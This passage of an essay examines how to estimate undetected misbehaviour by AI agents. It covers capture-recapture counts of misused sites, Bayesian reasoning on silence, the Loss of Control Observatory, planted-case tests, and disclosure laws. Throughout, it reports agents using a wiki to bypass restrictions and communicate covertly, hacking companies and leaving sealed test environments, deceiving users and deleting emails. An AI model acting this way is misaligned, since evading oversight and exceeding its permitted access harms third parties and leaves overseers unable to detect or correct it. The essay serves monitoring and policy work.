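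The same reasoning works for two teams that search for websites agents have misused. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of sites the teams find, m the number that both find, and N the unknown total. The first team's share of all sites should roughly equal its share of the second team's list, so n₁ / N = m / n₂, and

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the teams find 18 and 12 sites, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 18 × 12 / 6 = 36. Together they have found 24 different sites, so about 12 remain undiscovered. If they have only 2 in common, the estimated total is 108 and about 80 remain. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable, since one more shared site would cut it from 108 to 72.

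The formula assumes the searches are independent. If both teams follow the same lead, they will find many of the same sites, and the estimate will be too low. If the second team avoids sites the first has already reported, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

It also fails when some sites are much harder to find than others. Suppose agents misused 100 sites, of which search engines cover 30. Each team independently finds 18 of those 30 (60%) and none of the other 70. On average, the teams have 10.8 sites in common, so the formula gives 18 × 18 / 10.8 = 30. This estimate includes only the sites that search engines cover and omits the other 70.

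### Why the September counts can't be used

On 9 September, several investigators gave Reuters their counts of previously undisclosed sites: 18 from Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, 23 from Von Arx's group and at least 10 from Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). If Yoon's list and the Von Arx group's list had 9 sites in common, the formula would give an estimate of 46.

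That number would mean very little, because the searches weren't independent. Many of the investigators started from the DseWiki posts, and most found the same core of sites, as people following the same leads would. So the estimate would probably be too low, even for the group of agents the investigators were looking for.

Von Arx's group may not have searched separately, because it "tallied up credible finds", which could include other people's. The investigators may also have used different standards for what counted as agent activity, and Reuters could not verify each claim.

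The 12 sites in Nolan's headline can't be compared with the original report either. They are additional sites, found by people who knew about the first ones, so the overlap is zero by definition and the formula would divide by zero. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

A usable estimate would need two teams that began from different leads, agreed in advance on what counted as a find, and kept their lists secret from each other until the end. One could start from link scanners and the other from web archives. This secrecy would leave the owners of affected sites uninformed while the teams worked. The volunteers who shared new sites as soon as they found them helped site owners, but their finds can't be used for this kind of estimate.

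### What silence is worth

Outsiders have reported far more misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents than by any other company's. That could mean other companies' agents behave better, or that nobody has found their misbehaviour.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an operator's agents misbehaved, and a 15% chance that outsiders would have found and reported it if they had. Assume also that nobody makes false reports. If no report appears, then

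P(misbehaved | no report) = (0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.17 / 0.97 ≈ 17.5%.

The silence has lowered the probability of misbehaviour by only 2.5 percentage points. If outsiders had a 90% chance of finding the misbehaviour, silence would lower the probability to 2.4%. These inputs are invented, but silence is reassuring only if outsiders are likely to find misbehaviour when it occurs.

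A lack of recent reports is even weaker evidence of good behaviour. If outsiders had only a 3% chance of finding misbehaviour within a month, a month without reports would lower the probability of misbehaviour from 20% to about 19.5%. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. In June, a lack of reports would have been almost no evidence that Google's agents were behaving.

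Repeated searches help if they are different enough. If ten independent searches each had a 15% chance of success and all found nothing, the probability would fall from 20% to about 4.7%. Ten searches for the same phrases from DseWiki provide closer to one search's worth of evidence. If an operator's agents only used a private server, even a hundred searches of public websites would find nothing.

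### The Loss of Control Observatory

Observers can also find misbehaviour by collecting complaints from people who use agents. The largest collection is the Loss of Control Observatory, the source of the 698 incidents that Bollinger and colleagues cite. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs it, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute.

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap AI model removed the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post had clear evidence and that a mundane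 explanation was less plausible than a scheming-related one. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging duplicates left the 698 incidents.

The total depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left 182. Only one scored 8, and none scored higher. That incident, the attack on Scott Shambaugh, is the Observatory's strongest case, but it is still uncertain because Shambaugh himself gave a 25% chance that a person had ordered, approved or faked it.

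To check Claude's scoring, two people rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude scored 0.77 with their joint verdict. This is decent evidence that Claude applies the rubric about as well as a person. The check can't show how many real incidents the cheap model discarded in the first filter, because the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. If 1 in 10,000 of the 3.2 million discarded posts described a real incident, that filter alone missed about 320.

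Users probably never posted about most of the missed cases. Many have no account on X, and developers at companies often can't share the evidence because it is confidential. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. A case in which an agent misled a nurse or an accountant would be less likely to appear. Cases in which the user never noticed the deception would also be less likely to appear, so the Observatory's count could fall if agents became better at deceiving people.

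The researchers also found a steep rise, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. That is a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. They suggest that agents may be misbehaving more often, but accept that wider use or a change in what people report could also explain it. The count is roughly a product:

incidents counted = uses of agents × misbehaviour rate × share noticed × share posted.

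If the use of agents doubled, and the share of incidents people noticed and the share of those they posted about each rose by 57%, the Observatory's count would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the misbehaviour rate. The Observatory can't separate these factors because it has no record of how many times people used agents without incident.

The count later rose again, from 158 in June to 306 in July, bringing the total for 2026 to 1,664, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News reports accurately presented July as a near doubling, but 306 is slightly below the 319 from the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, July was a return to the level of early spring. Whether there appears to be an alarming trend therefore depends on which earlier month is compared with July.

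Incident counts depend heavily on where one looks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents from May through July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the Observatory counted 464 in June and July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the database held only a small fraction of the cases they had found earlier. This overlap is not well suited to a capture-recapture estimate of the total, because the database covers many other kinds of harm and both collections favour stories that spread widely. One episode, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the Observatory's 895 posts.

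### Planting cases and checking who finds them

The most direct way to measure what searchers miss is to plant cases and see how many they find. Suppose an operator, without telling the searchers, has 50 agents leave harmless traces of the same kinds that misbehaving agents leave, on sites whose owners have agreed. If the searchers find 6 of the 50, their recall is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 24%. If they found 20 real cases in the same period, the best estimate of the true number would be about 170, with a reasonable range of about 80 to 440.

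The planted cases would have to resemble the real ones, and nobody knows what the undiscovered ones look like. A test limited to wiki edits would only measure how well people find wiki edits. Bollinger and colleagues favour testing detection methods against real-world scenarios, but don't propose this design. The main drawback of planting cases is that it requires deception. Searchers might spend weeks on a fake case, or publicly accuse the wrong company, before the organisers revealed the test. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView objected strongly when researchers experimented on their forum without consent, and a wiki's users could well object too, even if its owner had agreed.

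Incidents that companies find in their own records can serve as a rough substitute, if the companies check whether outsiders had already found them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had hacked other organisations, PBS reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers' reviews that summer found incidents nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If outsiders had missed all three of Anthropic's, that would suggest low recall, but three cases are far too few to measure it. Intrusions during security tests may also be harder to find than messages on a wiki.

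### Access to platforms' logs

Website owners, cloud providers and link-shortening services have records that would fill many of the gaps in public data. For example, if agents had used a university's link shortener, the university could count their visits, and a cloud provider could tell which customer had rented a particular address. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for infrastructure providers to share data with independent monitors. They also propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry.

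Before the 2026 cases, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) had already argued, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, for linking information on where companhave built AI models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Linked records could supply the number of uses, which the Observatory lacks and would need to turn its counts into rates.

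Searching server logs for agents would seriously intrude on people's privacy, because the logs show which pages ordinary people visited and when, and a researcher would have to go through many people's records to find the agents. Von Arx's team faced a small version of this problem and tried to remove all personal information before publishing DseWiki's edits. A large platform could run the researchers' search itself and hand over only the matches. That would protect its users better, but the researchers would have to trust the platform's search, and they couldn't look through the remaining logs for kinds of misbehaviour they hadn't thought of.

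### Disclosure by operators

An operator can search its agents' full transcripts, including transcripts of runs that left no public trace, and it knows how many runs it searched. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, a rate that no outsider could have calculated. This rate covers only what the review looked for, which was models reaching the internet from test environments that should have been sealed.

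People who run the tests can also report quickly. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The incidents happened in July, so the delay was at most about five weeks. OpenAI (2026) published its own account the same day and credited two outside testing partners with identifying the incidents.

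An operator chooses what to disclose. By its own account in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack the day after it began investigating. It considered that attack a security incident and the wiki activity a case of misalignment. It did not disclose the wiki activity until researchers had published it, 75 days after visitors from addresses linked to the company first opened the site. Satter and Seetharaman report that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, heard from OpenAI only a few hours after Reuters had presented its findings to the company, in an unsigned email.

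Companies may also have more incidents than they can quickly examine. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios story quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An episode under investigation isn't necessarily misbehaviour, so this number can't be compared with the few dozen sites that volunteers had found. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it was prioritising cases by severity and effect on third parties. This makes sense for limiting harm, but it puts minor cases like wiki edits last, and those are the ones outsiders find most easily.

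Full disclosure would require companies to reveal some secrets about their models and training, and it could expose weaknesses that affected sites had not yet fixed. OpenAI promised in September to publish its own framework for reporting misalignment, SiliconANGLE reported. Mowshowitz argued that companies should no longer be able to choose whether to disclose, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the DseWiki case proved the need for mandatory rules, according to Fortune.

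### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two states have passed laws that require some reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with annual revenue above $500 million just 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

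These laws require companies to report some incidents, but they don't necessarily inform the public. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets and security details but means that an outsider who sees no news can't tell whether a company had nothing to report or reported it confidentially. The laws also cover only critical incidents. California's was in force throughout the activity on DseWiki, but it is far from obvious that thousands of notes on an old wiki would qualify. Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed, and Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do.

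The Observatory's researchers want to go further by requiring companies to monitor for serious incidents as well as report them, and by giving governments emergency powers to restrict an AI service temporarily, Eastern Eye reports. Speed is part of the reason. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that even the European Union's deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents would be too slow for an emergency that required action within hours.

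Matias and Zhang worry instead that rules for the largest developers leave out much of the risk. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were already circulating by early 2026. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that would also cover open models and agents. Like the Observatory, such a system would depend on reports from victims and users, because a person running a downloaded model at home has no compliance department and may not know what the agent did.
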